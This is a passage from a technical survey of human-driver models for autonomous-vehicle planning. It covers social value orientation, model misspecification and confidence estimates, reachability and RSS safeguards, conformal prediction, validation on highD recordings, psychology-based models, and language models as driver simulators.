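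Much as before, the planner predicts a path for each candidate angle and raises the probability of the angles whose paths resemble what the driver does. Its starting probabilities can come from psychology experiments, which classify about 50% of people as prosocial (near 45°) and 40% as individualistic (near 0°). But those experiments ask people to divide rewards, and someone who shares money fairly may still be unwilling to give up a gap on the highway.

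Schwarting and colleagues tested the method on 92 recorded merges from US Highway 101. The baseline treated other vehicles as obstacles that keep to their lanes.

| Prediction method | Mean squared position error |
|---|---|
| Non-interactive baseline | 1.00 |
| Game with selfish drivers | 0.95 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.82 |
| Game with a continually updated angle | 0.75 |

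This is the source of the reported 25% improvement. That figure is for squared error, so the typical error in metres falls by only about 13%. Most of the gain comes from the angle and little from the interaction, which is a good argument for adapting to individual drivers. But the weights on the reward features were learned from the same highway data, so the test doesn't show how much the angle would help a reward with weights set by hand.

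The angle probably does not measure personality. In a highway merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe, a driver looks selfish two seconds in, prosocial by the fifth second while dropping back to open a gap, and selfish again after the other car has merged. A stable preference would be unlikely to change twice in one merge. Merging drivers also had more competitive angles than the others (p < .002), which may reflect the need to merge more than the drivers' personalities. *SocialTraj* (2025), which uses the angle in a learned trajectory predictor, assumes that preferences stay consistent over short periods. The highway example suggests instead that the angle is partly an adjustable parameter that compensates for the model's other errors.

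Like the estimate of attention, this estimate depends on interaction. In a simulated merge with a driver whose true angle was 80°, the estimate was vague and inaccurate until the car neared the end of its lane, then converged quickly, and drifted away again after the merge. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) computes an angle at every moment of an encounter between a pedestrian and a vehicle, partly by comparing the agent's speed with the human average, so the method needs recordings to calculate that average.

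*SocialDriveGen* (2025) makes the more basic objection that a single angle cannot distinguish a reckless driver, who cares little about their own outcome or anyone else's, from a selfish driver, who cares a great deal about their own. Because cos φ and sin φ cannot both be small, a low weight on one reward forces a high weight on the other. The paper also argues that drivers usually can't see what another driver is trying to achieve, so they can be considerate only about things they can infer, such as the other's safety and comfort.

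The same problem arises with the distracted driver in the merge example. This driver makes little room for the car, so an SVO estimate would probably come out as selfish. That estimate, like the low weight on distance, would stop being accurate once the driver looked up.

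## Noticing a driver the model does not fit, and staying safe

When a planner updates its belief about a driver, it can only shift probability among the candidates an engineer gave it. Suppose the car in the merge example cuts in 10 m ahead, and the driver speeds up by 2 m/s to close the gap. Two seconds later the vehicles are 6 m apart. The planner started with equal probability on its two candidates, attentive and distracted. After the update, the probability of "attentive" is about 0.00000015. The planner now assigns almost all the probability to "distracted", and it predicts that a distracted driver will slow by 1.43 m/s. But this driver may have seen the car and be blocking it on purpose.

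Better weights would not have helped, because with any positive weights the best response in this model is to slow down. Speeding up fits the model only as a random deviation. This is called *misspecification*, which means that no setting of the model's parameters matches the real driver.

### Why the update becomes so sure

At the observed action, the attentive bell curve has a height of 0.000000006 and the distracted one a height of 0.041. When Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities, these heights affect the result only through their ratio, about 6.7 million to one. The distracted model also fits badly, since it gives only a 3.5% chance that a driver will speed up by 2 m/s or more, but the rescaled probabilities do not show this.

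*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) points out that methods that infer a person's objective from a set of hypotheses work out which hypothesis might be correct, not whether any of them is. More observations usually make this problem worse, because each one multiplies the odds again and the belief settles on the least bad candidate. A planner that probes to reduce the entropy of its belief will then stop probing, because the entropy is already close to zero.

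The missing information is in the denominator of Bayes' rule, which the ordinary update divides by and then discards. This denominator is the average height of the curves at the observed action. It is 0.020 for this driver, but would have been 0.24 for one who slowed by 4 m/s.

### Treating β as confidence in the model

One remedy is to infer β along with the weights. A low β then means that the model predicts this driver poorly, for whatever reason. Suppose the planner considers β = 0.1 and β = 0.01 for each type of driver, with all four combinations equally likely at first. After the driver speeds up by 2 m/s, the probabilities are:

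| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| **Attentive** | almost 0 | 0.18 |
| **Distracted** | 0.34 | 0.48 |

The low β now has a probability of 0.66, and "attentive" stays at 0.18 instead of falling to nearly zero. The predictions also widen. The chance that a driver will speed up by 2 m/s or more rises from 3.5% under the distracted model alone to 15%.

A planner has to use all of this wider distribution. The average predicted slowdown has risen from 1.43 to 1.88 m/s because "attentive" has regained probability, so a planner that uses only the average would expect more room from a driver who has just refused to give any.

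Detection can also be slow. The distracted model allows for a wide range of behaviour, so a second surge of 2 m/s would raise the probability of the low β only from 0.66 to 0.69. A single surge of 4 m/s would have raised it to 0.94. A low β also doesn't identify the cause. The driver may be blocking or erratic, or the engineer may have set all the weights on too large a scale, since behaviour depends only on the product of β and the reward.

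If the engineer can guess what kind of driver is missing, adding it as a new candidate is better than inferring β, which is meant for drivers nobody thought of. For example, a driver with equal weights who wants a gap of only 5 m, instead of 20, would speed up by exactly 2 m/s. If the engineer adds this driver to the original two and gives all three equal starting probabilities, the same observation raises the new candidate's probability to 0.91, and the planner can predict what the driver will do next.

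### Tests with pedestrians and a robot arm

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, proposed treating β as confidence in the model. They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated four-rotor drone crossed the same space. The planner's model assumed that people walk straight to a known destination. The planner kept a probability distribution over about ten values of β and gave older observations less weight, so that its confidence could recover. For comparison, two other planners used a fixed β, one at 10 (confident) and the other at 0.05 (unsure).

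When people walked straight to the known destination, inferring β made the planner neither less safe nor slower. In another test, people detoured around a coffee spill that the model left out. The planner that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner, while the other two planners came closer to the person. When people walked to a destination missing from the model, all three kept similar distances, but the planner that inferred β was several seconds faster. It is a little surprising that constant caution was not the safest policy in these tests.

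In *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (2020), Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues extended the analysis and flew a small quadcopter in the same space as a pedestrian. The method has since become much faster. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026), Lu, Bui and colleagues run it 125 times per second on a graphics processor, for a robot moving among several walking people.

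None of these tests involved traffic. Fisac's model also assumes that the person does not react to the robot, and a person in a replayed recording cannot react. The results are good evidence that β can reveal an obstacle or destination missing from the model, but they provide little evidence about how β would work in a merge, where the robot has to predict the driver's reaction.

Bobu and colleagues applied the same idea to a robot arm learning what people want. Twelve people guided the arm as it carried a cup. When they kept the cup away from a laptop, a feature the robot's model included, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led to high confidence in the right weights. When they kept it away from their own bodies, which the model did not include, confidence was low for all candidate weights. In a later study, 12 people corrected the arm as it moved. When the model lacked the feature they cared about,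 a robot that discounted corrections its model explained poorly ended up closer to the desired behaviour than one that treated them all as reliable (p = 0.001). When the model included the feature, the two robots did not differ significantly.

The method failed when a known feature was correlated with the missing one. From a different starting position, some people who steered the cup away from their bodies also steered it away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Similarly, a driver who slowed by 4 m/s because of brake lights further ahead would fit the attentive model perfectly, so β would stay high and the planner would rely on the driver to yield, even though the driver never intended to.

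### Guarding against everything a driver could do

A safeguard that doesn't depend on the reward model is to plan for anything the driver is physically able to do. A *forward reachable set* contains every position a vehicle could reach within a given time. Suppose a driver at 10 m/s can accelerate at 3 m/s² or brake at 9 m/s². After two seconds they could have travelled between 5.6 and 26 m, a range of about 20 m. If the vehicles in the next lane are 4.5 m long and their front bumpers are 16.5 m apart, the reachable sets of neighbouring vehicles overlap. No part of the lane is then certain to be free, so the car waits at the end of its own lane as if it had no driver model.

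A *backward reachable tube* is less restrictive because it accounts for the car's ability to react. The driver is still modeled as trying to crash, and the tube contains every situation from which they could force a collision within the time horizon, whatever the car does. The planner controls the car until the vehicles reach the edge of the tube, when a safety monitor takes over and steers the car away from danger.

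*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) combined the tube with a reward model. Its monitor guards only against manoeuvres that are reasonably likely under the reward model. It infers both β and whether the driver is leading or following. If the driver fits neither role, β falls, all manoeuvres become about equally likely, and the tube grows back to the full worst case.

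They tested it with simulated drivers at a roundabout, with 20 runs for each type. The override rate measures how often the monitor took control from the planner:

| Simulated driver | Override rate, full worst case | Override rate, adjusted for confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the reward model | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Follows it with noise | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Holds constant controls | 42.1 | 41.7 |

There were no collisions with either monitor, and with the first type of driver the car's reward was about 28% higher under the adjusted monitor. Results were similar for lane changes on a simulated highway. When Tian and colleagues removed the confidence estimate, so that the monitor always relied on the reward model, 25% of the runs with the third driver ended in a collision.

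This is the most direct evidence that inferring β helps in driving, but it is limited. Having no collisions in 20 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 14%. The third driver ignored the car but did not try to block it. The reward weights came from recorded driving, so the test does not cover a hand-set reward.

Another of their tests shows that the confidence estimate β cannot replace a model of interaction. They kept β but assumed that drivers don't react to the car. Against a driver who did react, the override rate was 24.7, about the same as for the full worst case. Without a model of those reactions, the car's predictions are poor for drivers who make room for it, so it becomes most cautious around them.

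Even the adjusted monitor is more cautious than people are. Tian and colleagues replayed 200 recorded interactions between pairs of cars and found that human drivers entered situations the monitor would have flagged as unsafe. Drivers entered even the smallest tube the method could produce, which used the controls they were about to apply.

β is not the only measure of misfit that a monitor of this kind can use. In *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?*, Samavi, Shkurti and Schoellig measure how far a vehicle strayed from a prediction made 0.2 seconds earlier. When they added this error to a reward fitted to human lane changes, so that a collision with an erratic vehicle counted for more, the generated paths came 5.9% closer to human ones on 163 test lane changes. The gain ranged from 1% to 14% between sets of recordings. People probably keep away from erratic drivers, but the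 effect looks modest. An engineer who borrows settings from published monitors should check what β means in each, because in *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) a large β stands for low confidence.

### A formal following distance

A much simpler safeguard is a minimum distance with a proof attached. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, call their version Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Suppose the vehicle in front brakes at up to b_front. The vehicle behind may accelerate at up to a during a response time ρ, and then brakes at b_rear or harder. The rear vehicle will not hit the front one if the distance is at least

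d = v_rear·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_rear + aρ)² / (2b_rear) − v_front² / (2b_front)

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear vehicle needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front vehicle covers while stopping.

If the distance becomes too short, the rear vehicle must start braking within the response time and keep braking until the distance is safe again. The proof goes from one safe moment to the next, showing that a rear vehicle that starts at a safe distance and responds this way cannot hit the one ahead before the distance is safe again or the rear vehicle has stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that verifies every step of a proof, to check the rule for motion along the lane.

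The proof is only as good as the numbers in the formula, and these are assumptions about people. Take a driver at 10 m/s behind a car at the same speed, with a = 0.73 m/s². Jin gives 1 second as a typical reaction time before braking and about 9 m/s² for emergency braking on a dry road, which can serve as ρ and b_front. The safe distance then depends on how hard the driver behind will brake:

| Assumed braking by the driver behind | Safe distance |
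|---|---|
| 1.67 m/s² (comfortable) | 39.3 m |
| 6 m/s² | 14.4 m |
| 9 m/s² (emergency) | 11.2 m |

Cutting in 10 m ahead fails in all three cases. If the car needs the middle distance both in front and behind, the gap must be 33 m, but the planner in the merge example required 20.5 m and the gap in traffic is 12 m. The driver who speeds up to block the car also breaks the rule's assumptions, because gaining 2 m/s within the one-second response time takes an acceleration of 2 m/s², more than the 0.73 m/s² the rule assumes. Using the higher acceleration raises the middle distance to 17.4 m.

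Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. If the car assumed that the vehicle ahead could stop instantly, it would have to treat every vehicle as if it were standing still, and traffic could not flow normally. They therefore want regulators to set the parameters, which would at least make the assumptions public.

RSS also aims only to stop the car from causing accidents, because no car can rule out being in one. A car surrounded by traffic on a highway has no action that protects it from every neighbour, so it can follow the rule perfectly and still be hit by a driver who doesn't.

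### Keeping a way out

Another safeguard is for the car to begin a merge only while it can still abandon it. When the car's lane is ending, the natural way to do that is to stop before the lane runs out. Jin's formula for the stopping distance is vτ′ + v²/(2b), where v is the speed, τ′ the reaction time and b the braking deceleration. At 10 m/s, a car that takes one second to notice that the driver isn't making room needs 40 m to stop comfortably, or 16 m in an emergency. With less than 16 m of lane left, it can no longer abandon the merge by braking in its own lane, whatever the driver does.

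This safeguard conflicts with caution about the driver. If the car assumes the driver is distracted and needs a final gap of 15 m, it must gain 3 m before cutting in. Gaining 3 m while traveling 1 m/s faster than the traffic takes three seconds and uses 33 m of lane. The car then starts the merge from a better position but has lost most of the distance it would need to stop comfortably.

An escape also works only if the car notices the problem early. Nakamura and Bansal (2022) tested this in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, using two scenes from real traffic recordings, with the car approaching an intersection at 21 m/s. A driver made an unexpected U-turn from the rightmost lane in one scene and ran a stop sign in the other. A neural network predicted the drivers' actions, and the planner widened these predictions when the network had recently been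 wrong.

| Scene | Warning distance with confidence estimate | Warning distance without it |
|---|---|---|
| U-turn | 52 m | 10 m |
| Stop sign | 48 m | 6 m |

With the early warning, the car stopped in time in both scenes by braking at less than 5 m/s². Without it, the car braked at the maximum of 10 m/s² and still crashed.

These two scenes illustrate the method but hardly test it, because Nakamura and Bansal chose cases in which the network was likely to fail and tuned the lowest confidence level by hand on the same cases. Their reachable set is also far from a worst case. For each control at each moment, it covers only the middle 7.5% of the predicted range at full confidence and about 41% of the original range at the lowest confidence. The set is wider than these percentages suggest, because the driver may stay at the edge of the range for the full three seconds, but it does not guarantee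 safety.

Stopping also depends on other drivers. If the car stops in the ending lane, the driver behind it has to stop too. If the car has already edged over the line, other drivers also have to keep out of the space it left until it returns.

### Prediction sets calibrated on data

*Conformal prediction* sets a safety radius from measured prediction errors instead of guesses about how far a driver might deviate. The engineer collects recordings that the predictor was not trained on and notes the largest position error in each. With 99 recordings and a target of 95%, the radius is the 95th smallest of these errors. If that is 3 m, the planner keeps an extra 3 m from every predicted position. The driver's whole path will then stay within the radius with a probability of at least 95%, however bad the predictor is, though a poor reward model leads to a larger radius.

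The guarantee requires the new situation to be statistically interchangeable with the recorded ones. *When Environments Shift* (2026) points out that changes in traffic density, visibility or social norms break this condition. In a merge, the car's own driving breaks it too. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a circular problem in which the radius determines how the car drives, which changes how people behave, which in turn changes the radius that would have been right. Recordings of people reacting to a car that drives cautiously don't show how far they will deviate when it drives more assertively.

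Their solution is to change the car's driving in small steps. The car starts with a radius large enough to be safe, drives that way repeatedly, and measures the errors again. Before it adopts a new plan, it enlarges the measured radius in proportion to how much the plan has changed. They demonstrated the method on a car with a pedestrian and on a quadcopter, and report that it is the first to give valid safety guarantees when people react to the vehicle.

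However, this method needs a lot of driving data. The formula lowers the allowed failure rate α to α − √(ln(1/δ)/2n), which must stay above zero. Here n is the number of runs and δ is the accepted chance that the calibration is misleading. With α and δ both at 5%, that takes about 600 runs for every change of plan, and with α at 1%, about 15,000. An engineer who chose a reward model because there were no recordings cannot start with this method.

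The method also assumes a known limit on how much people's behaviour changes when the car's plan changes slightly. That may be reasonable for a pedestrian who responds by walking a little faster or slower. But a driver might let the car in at one speed and close the gap if the car goes slightly faster, and that change could exceed any limit small enough to be useful.

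## Testing the model on recorded driving

Safeguards limit the damage from a bad driver model, but a car that keeps relying on them drives timidly again. An engineer can test the model before using it on the road by comparing its predictions with recordings of real drivers. This works for both hand-set and fitted weights, and several large collections of recordings are free to use.

In 2021, Siebinga and colleagues knew of no such test for the IDM or for rewards fitted by IRL, the two driver models most common in planners of this kind. Researchers had tried their planners on simulated drivers, or on people driving in a top-down view on a screen, who felt no motion and faced no risk. Siebinga's group proposed a test procedure and applied it to their copy of the 2016 driver model.

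### Checking the manoeuvre before the margins

The engineer starts with recordings of drivers who did not know they were being recorded, since people who know may drive differently. A program then extracts every scene of one kind, such as lane changes to the left. Choosing scenes by hand, or keeping only vehicles that reach a certain speed, would remove the variety that makes the test worthwhile.

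Next, the engineer lets the model drive in each scene and sorts the results by manoeuvre. On a highway without exits, four categories are enough: the modelled driver collides, leaves the road, changes lanes or stays behind the vehicle ahead. If people do perform the model's manoeuvre in such scenes, the engineer then compares how the model and the people carried it out, for instance how much room they left.

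The order matters because the usual score, the average distance between the predicted and real paths, can be low even when the model wrongly predicts a crash. Suppose a person drives straight ahead with 2 m of clear road between their car and a vehicle in the next lane. One model predicts that the person will drift 2.1 m toward the other vehicle during the last second of a five-second prediction and hit it. Its average error is about 0.2 m. Another model predicts the correct lane and no crash, but a speed that is 1 m/s too low. Its average error is 2.5 m, about twelve times as large.

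The problem also affects predictors that learn from data. *Beyond RMSE* (Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues, 2022) trained three of them on recordings from two American highways. All three captured that a vehicle with a clear head start tends to reach the merging point first. But they struggled, to varying degrees, to predict when highway drivers would change lanes to let others in, and their predicted lane changes left too little room. Merging cars depend on drivers making room for them, and a model's average error does not show whether it can predict this.

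### The test on German highways

Siebinga and colleagues used the highD dataset. According to *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026), it contains about 110,000 vehicle paths that drones recorded over six German highways near Cologne in 2017 and 2018. They dropped the three recordings with a merging lane and extracted all 5,581 single lane changes to the left from the other 57. The test was very easy for the model because they fitted a separate set of weights to each lane change, started the modelled driver in the same scene, and gave it exact knowledge of where the vehicles around it would go.

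For 2,302 of the lane changes (41%), the fitting procedure found no weights. In 97% of these cases, it was pushing the speed weight toward the wrong sign, which would have rewarded the driver for straying from the desired speed. The desired speed was the highest speed in that vehicle's recording. A driver who reaches it only at the end spends most of the recording well below it, and over a fraction of a second that probably looks like a preference for going slowly. Forcing the weight to keep its sign might have helped, but the researchers did not try this. Setting the weights by hand avoids the problem because the engineer chooses the sign.

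The other 3,279 models did this:

| Manoeuvre | Models | Share | People in the same scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes | 1,318 | 40.2% | 100% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% | 0% |
| Stayed behind | 593 | 18.1% | 0% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% | 0% |

If the failed fits count as failures, the model reproduced only 24% of the lane changes.

Even the models' successful lane changes were tighter than the human ones. The average time gap to the vehicle ahead when crossing the line was 1.05 s for people and 0.85 s for the models. *Time to collision* is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking. Its inverse, which rises as a crash gets nearer, averaged 0.19 per second for people and 0.47 for the models, corresponding to about 5.3 and 2.1 seconds. Both differences are small compared with the spread (Cohen's d of 0.23 for the time gap and 0.30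 for the inverse time to collision), so a minority of very tight lane changes may account for much of the difference in inverse time to collision. The models that stayed behind mostly tailgated, whereas people stay close to a distance they prefer.

A planner that used this model would often brake for crashes that were not going to happen, because it would overestimate how aggressive people are. It might also speed up beside a driver it had predicted would stay in lane, just as that driver moved over.

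### Where the errors came from

Siebinga's group looked for causes by replaying several of the modelled drives, chosen at random. They did not count how often each cause occurred.

One cause was known before the test. German drivers must use the rightmost lane when it is free, so most lane changes to the right happen simply because there is room. The reward has no feature for this rule, so the test excluded lane changes to the right, and the 40.2% therefore makes the model look better than it is.

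The modelled driver's planning horizon was also too short to account for some lane changes. In some recordings, a person moved into a slow, crowded left lane to get past a truck much further ahead. This move is a disadvantage at first and helps only many seconds later. The modelled driver looked just 0.2 seconds ahead. At the average speed in these recordings (29.7 m/s), a vehicle travels about 6 m in that time, and moving closer to other vehicles brings no benefit within that distance.

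The third cause explains many of the collisions. The penalty for being near another vehicle had a fixed shape, which reached much further along the road than across it, and fitting could change only its weight. Suppose that moving left raises the closeness feature from 0.1 to 0.6 and gains nothing within the horizon. Any positive weight makes this a bad move, but a lower weight makes it less bad, so fitting the model to a person who carefully changed lanes this way lowers the weight. If the weight drops to 1, the modelled driver still doesn't change lanes, since that would add 0.5 to the penalty. It stays in its lane and catches up with the vehicle ahead, where the penalty for even a complete overlap is only 1 per time step. If slowing down would reduce its reward by more than that, it drives into the other vehicle.

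Siebinga and colleagues conclude that fitting made a flawed reward worse. They would have expected the same reward with hand-picked weights to get the timing and margins of lane changes wrong but to cause fewer collisions, though they did not test this. Their conclusion is encouraging for an engineer without recordings, and it qualifies the earlier comparisons in which fitted weights beat hand-tuned ones. Fitting improves a reward if its features can describe what people do, but may otherwise damage it. A higher collision weight would probably have turned many of the crashes into cautious following, which is safer to plan around but still the wrong prediction for a driver about to change lanes.

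*Planning Around Human Drivers with Approximate Reward Models* proposes replacing the distance-based collision feature with one based on time to collision, because changing the size or shape of a distance-based penalty would not be enough.

### How far the result carries

The most serious objection to this test is its short planning horizon. Siebinga's group kept the original model's five planning steps but matched the length of each step to the recordings, which have 25 frames per second, so the model planned only 0.2 seconds ahead. They say that longer horizons remain to be tested, so some of the failures may be due to this setting and not to reward models in general.

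*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much the horizon matters. The study used recordings of 47 people playing a driving game in which the aim was to overtake every car on a three-lane highway. Its model mixes planners that look between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds ahead, in proportions that depend on the situation. On episodes not used for fitting, the model's most likely action matched the person's in 71.8% of cases, compared with 62.9% for a standard IRL model with an unlimited horizon and 65.4% for one with a fixed horizon of 2.4 seconds. This suggests that no single horizon suits a driver at all times. None of these horizons is as short as 0.2 seconds, so the study doesn't show what a longer one would have done for the highD test.

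A simple rule based on time to collision scored 79.4%, higher than all three models. But when the models and the rule drove whole episodes by themselves, the mixed-horizon model came closer than the rule to how often the players overtook everybody. Its share of such episodes differed from the players' share by 11.9 percentage points, compared with 14.6 for the rule.

Another objection is that each model learned from a single lane change. Siebinga and colleagues expect that more recordings would help only slightly, because the problem was the features. That seems right for the missing rule and the collision shape, but it is less clear for the failed fits, since a longer recording of the same driver would have given a better idea of their preferred speed.

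Some details of the simulation may also have caused extra crashes. The surrounding vehicles followed their recorded paths, so a vehicle behind could not brake for a modelled driver who slowed down. The modelled drivers could also accelerate at up to 20 m/s², the highest value in the recordings and far more than an ordinary car can manage. The test did not include a planner, and a car with one might tolerate some of these errors. Siebinga's group recommend that engineers work out how large an error their own planner can handle before judging a driver model.

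Later work on the same recordings shows that richer features help somewhat. Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, predicted whether a driver would cut into a small gap ahead of another vehicle. The most precise of the fitted models was right in 51% of its cut-in predictions but found only 24% of the real cut-ins. A version with added features, mainly about the preceding half second, found 49% of them and was right in 42% of its cut-in predictions. Both were wrong more often overall than a rule that never predicts a cut-in, though that rule would be useless as a warning.

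Song also reports that a model with a utility specified in advance found 39% of the cut-ins, but only 4.4% of its cut-in predictions were right. Cut-ins made up 21.5% of the cases, so a model that finds 39% of them must be right in at least 8.4% of its cut-in predictions, however many false alarms it raises. The reported figures are therefore inconsistent and are not reliable evidence against hand-written rewards. The fitted models also score a cut-in the same whether or not the other driver yields, so we can learn little from them about how drivers respond to each other.

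### Models built from psychology

If the assumptions around the weights are the problem, a model could instead start from what psychologists know about drivers. In *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) had pairs of people merge where two roads became one. Neither driver had the right of way, and each controlled only the pedals and saw both vehicles from above. They were told to keep their starting speed of about 10 m/s but avoid a collision. In each of the 11 starting conditions, the vehicles would collide if neither driver reacted. The drivers picked an acceleration, held it, and changed it at a few distinct moments, rather than adjusting their speed continuously.

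Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior*, built a model of both drivers around this pattern. Each modelled driver plans a constant acceleration for the next 6 seconds by minimising

J = Σ [(v_t − v_d)² + a_t²]

where v_t is the speed at time t, v_d the desired speed and a_t the acceleration. This looks like an ordinary reward with the sign reversed, but it has no term for collisions. The driver instead estimates where the other vehicle will be, based on its position, speed and recent acceleration, and works out the probability of a collision. If this risk exceeds a personal threshold, the driver makes a new plan that brings it down. If the risk stays below a second, lower threshold for 1.6 seconds, the driver returns to normal driving. Between these moments the plan stays as it is, much as in the earlier model of drivers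 who notice late.

The researchers simulated the same 990 trials that the nine pairs had driven. The model collided in 29 and the people in 28. The average gap at the merging point was 4.8 m for the model and 4.5 m for the people. The model also reproduced pairs in which one driver did nearly all the collision avoidance. These are good results because the researchers set each driver's thresholds using only how much that driver had changed speed one second after gaining control, not the gaps or the collisions. However, they set ten more parameters by hand and tuned some of them to the same data. The model also sometimes stopped a vehicle completely, which no person did.

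This design avoids the failure in the highway test because a modelled driver cannot accept more risk in exchange for more progress. But each trial shows only whether a driver's threshold was crossed, so locating the threshold takes many trials, and a car in a real merge gets only one trial. The model also leaves out steering, indicators and right of way, and it would need changes to handle a driver who might change lanes instead of braking.

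Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, asked how much psychology such a model needs. They studied drivers and pedestrians at a crossing, and began with five habits that other researchers had already observed:

- Drivers speed up to claim priority.
- Drivers brake harder than necessary, and stop short, to encourage a pedestrian to cross.
- Pedestrians hesitate in front of a car that is yielding.
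- Pedestrians hesitate before using a gap in front of a car that is not yielding.
- Pedestrians start to cross before a yielding car has stopped.

Their basic reward model rewarded progress and penalised effort, being on a collision course and breaking priority rules, and it looked half a second ahead. Over a wide range of parameter values, it reproduced only the hesitation in front of a yielding car and the early start. They then tried 36 versions without randomness, with different assumptions about how people look ahead and read each other. Stopping short appeared only when the modelled driver considered the longer future and also understood that the pedestrian would respond to the car. Such a driver brakes harder because the pedestrian will then cross sooner, which saves the driver time later. The terms for progress and effort were the same as before, so here too the basic model had missed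 a reason to act because its horizon was too short.

Some of the 36 versions hesitated before a gap, but none of them also showed the other four habits. Randomness could produce the hesitation, depending on where it was added. When the researchers added noise to the values of the pedestrian's options, which is close to what β represents, walking speeds varied in both directions with no tendency to slow down. When they instead made the pedestrian's view of the car noisy, the pedestrian slowed down, because a car that arrives sooner than expected is much worse than one that arrives later. Lowering β therefore cannot reproduce this caution.

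The final model also predicted behaviour in experiments that the researchers had not fitted it to. In 7,200 trials with 60 people in a virtual-reality simulator, it predicted that pedestrians would tend to cross either early or when the yielding car had almost stopped. The researchers had used these data to choose between versions of the model, so the second experiment is a more independent test. In that experiment, 32 drivers and 32 pedestrians met 1,280 times in a shared simulation, and the model predicted well how the time gap and a zebra crossing affected who went first. For both comparisons, the researchers removed parameter settings that left somebody standing still forever.

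An engineer without recordings could copy this approach. The researchers narrowed down the parameters by requiring the model to reproduce habits already described in the literature, which is a stricter test than checking that a simulation looks plausible. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, the paper behind the two-driver model's framework, takes the findings as a sign that simple rational models cannot solve the problem. That may be slightly overstated, since the successful model still chooses the action with the highest value. But Markkula's group call modelling these interactions "a formidable challenge", and they covered only one driver and one pedestrian on straight paths.

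### Language models as drivers

A general-purpose language model is trained on a great deal of text about driving, so it might predict drivers without any fitting. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov, 2026) tested this on the two-driver merging task with OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models date from the first half of 2025, so newer ones may do better. Two copies of the same model drove the two vehicles. Once per second, each copy received the speeds and distances as text, along with instructions to avoid collisions, keep a cautious distance and drive like a person. It replied with a decision to merge first or yield, an acceleration plan for the next 4 seconds and a short explanation.

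Each model drove 110 trials, ten for each starting condition:

| | People | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a collision | 2.83% | 0% | 25.45% |
| Average gap at the merging point | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Average deviation from starting speed | 0.66 m/s | 1.34 m/s | 0.70 m/s |
| Both drivers clearly changed speed | 53.0% | 94.5% | 42.7% |

(The average human gap differs from the 4.5 m given earlier for the same experiment, so gaps are comparable only within each paper.)

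The average gap is also misleading for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It matches the human average to within a centimetre because it excludes the trials that ended in a collision, and the model collided nine times as often as people did. The predictions from o3 err in the other direction, and a planner that relied on them would expect people to leave over 5 m more room than they do.

Both models reproduced the human habit of holding an acceleration and then changing it, and in both, the vehicle due to arrive earlier was more likely to merge first. But when two vehicles are due to arrive together, people tend to let the slower one go first, since it is closer. Relative speed had no clear effect on o3, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro the faster vehicle was more likely to go first.

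The wording of the instructions mattered a lot, and its effects differed between models. When Mohammad's group stopped showing o3 its previous plan, o3 began to respond to speed as people do. The same change made Gemini 2.5 Pro less human-like overall, although its collision rate fell to 16.36%. Removing the instruction to drive like a person lowered that rate to 14.55%. So an engineer who uses a language model still has to adjust it by hand, through instructions whose effects are harder to predict than those of a weight on speed or distance. The planner would also need a new set of replies for every move it considered, and in this test each vehicle got only one reply per second.

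## Comparing rough reward models with models learned from data

Recordings show how inaccurate a driver model's predictions are, but not whether the car would drive better with another kind of model. Swamy and colleagues tested this in 2019 by having a simulated car plan with a reward model or a black-box model, giving each model increasing amounts of data, and comparing the rewards the car earned.

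### Merging ahead of a driver

The car starts in the middle of three lanes, and two trucks ahead of it block the middle and right lanes. A driver is behind it, in the middle or left lane. The car does best if it moves left in front of the driver, who then has to make room. It can also wait for the driver to pass and then merge behind them, but it makes much less progress that way.

| Method | Data | Result |
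|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Driver near a car that holds a constant speed | Merged ahead from the start and improved with data |
| Black box, passive data | The same | Kept merging behind |
| Black box, own data | The car's own drives, with the model refitted as it went | Kept merging behind |
| Black box, ideal data | Also drives by a car that already knew the driver | Caught up, with about ten times as much data |
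| Model-free | The car's own trial and error | Needed several orders of magnitude more data and never caught up |

Saying that the black-box model "caught up" with the reward model may slightly overstate the result. According to the paper's text, the black-box model matched the reward model when given ideal data, but according to a figure caption, the car still let the driver pass first on average.

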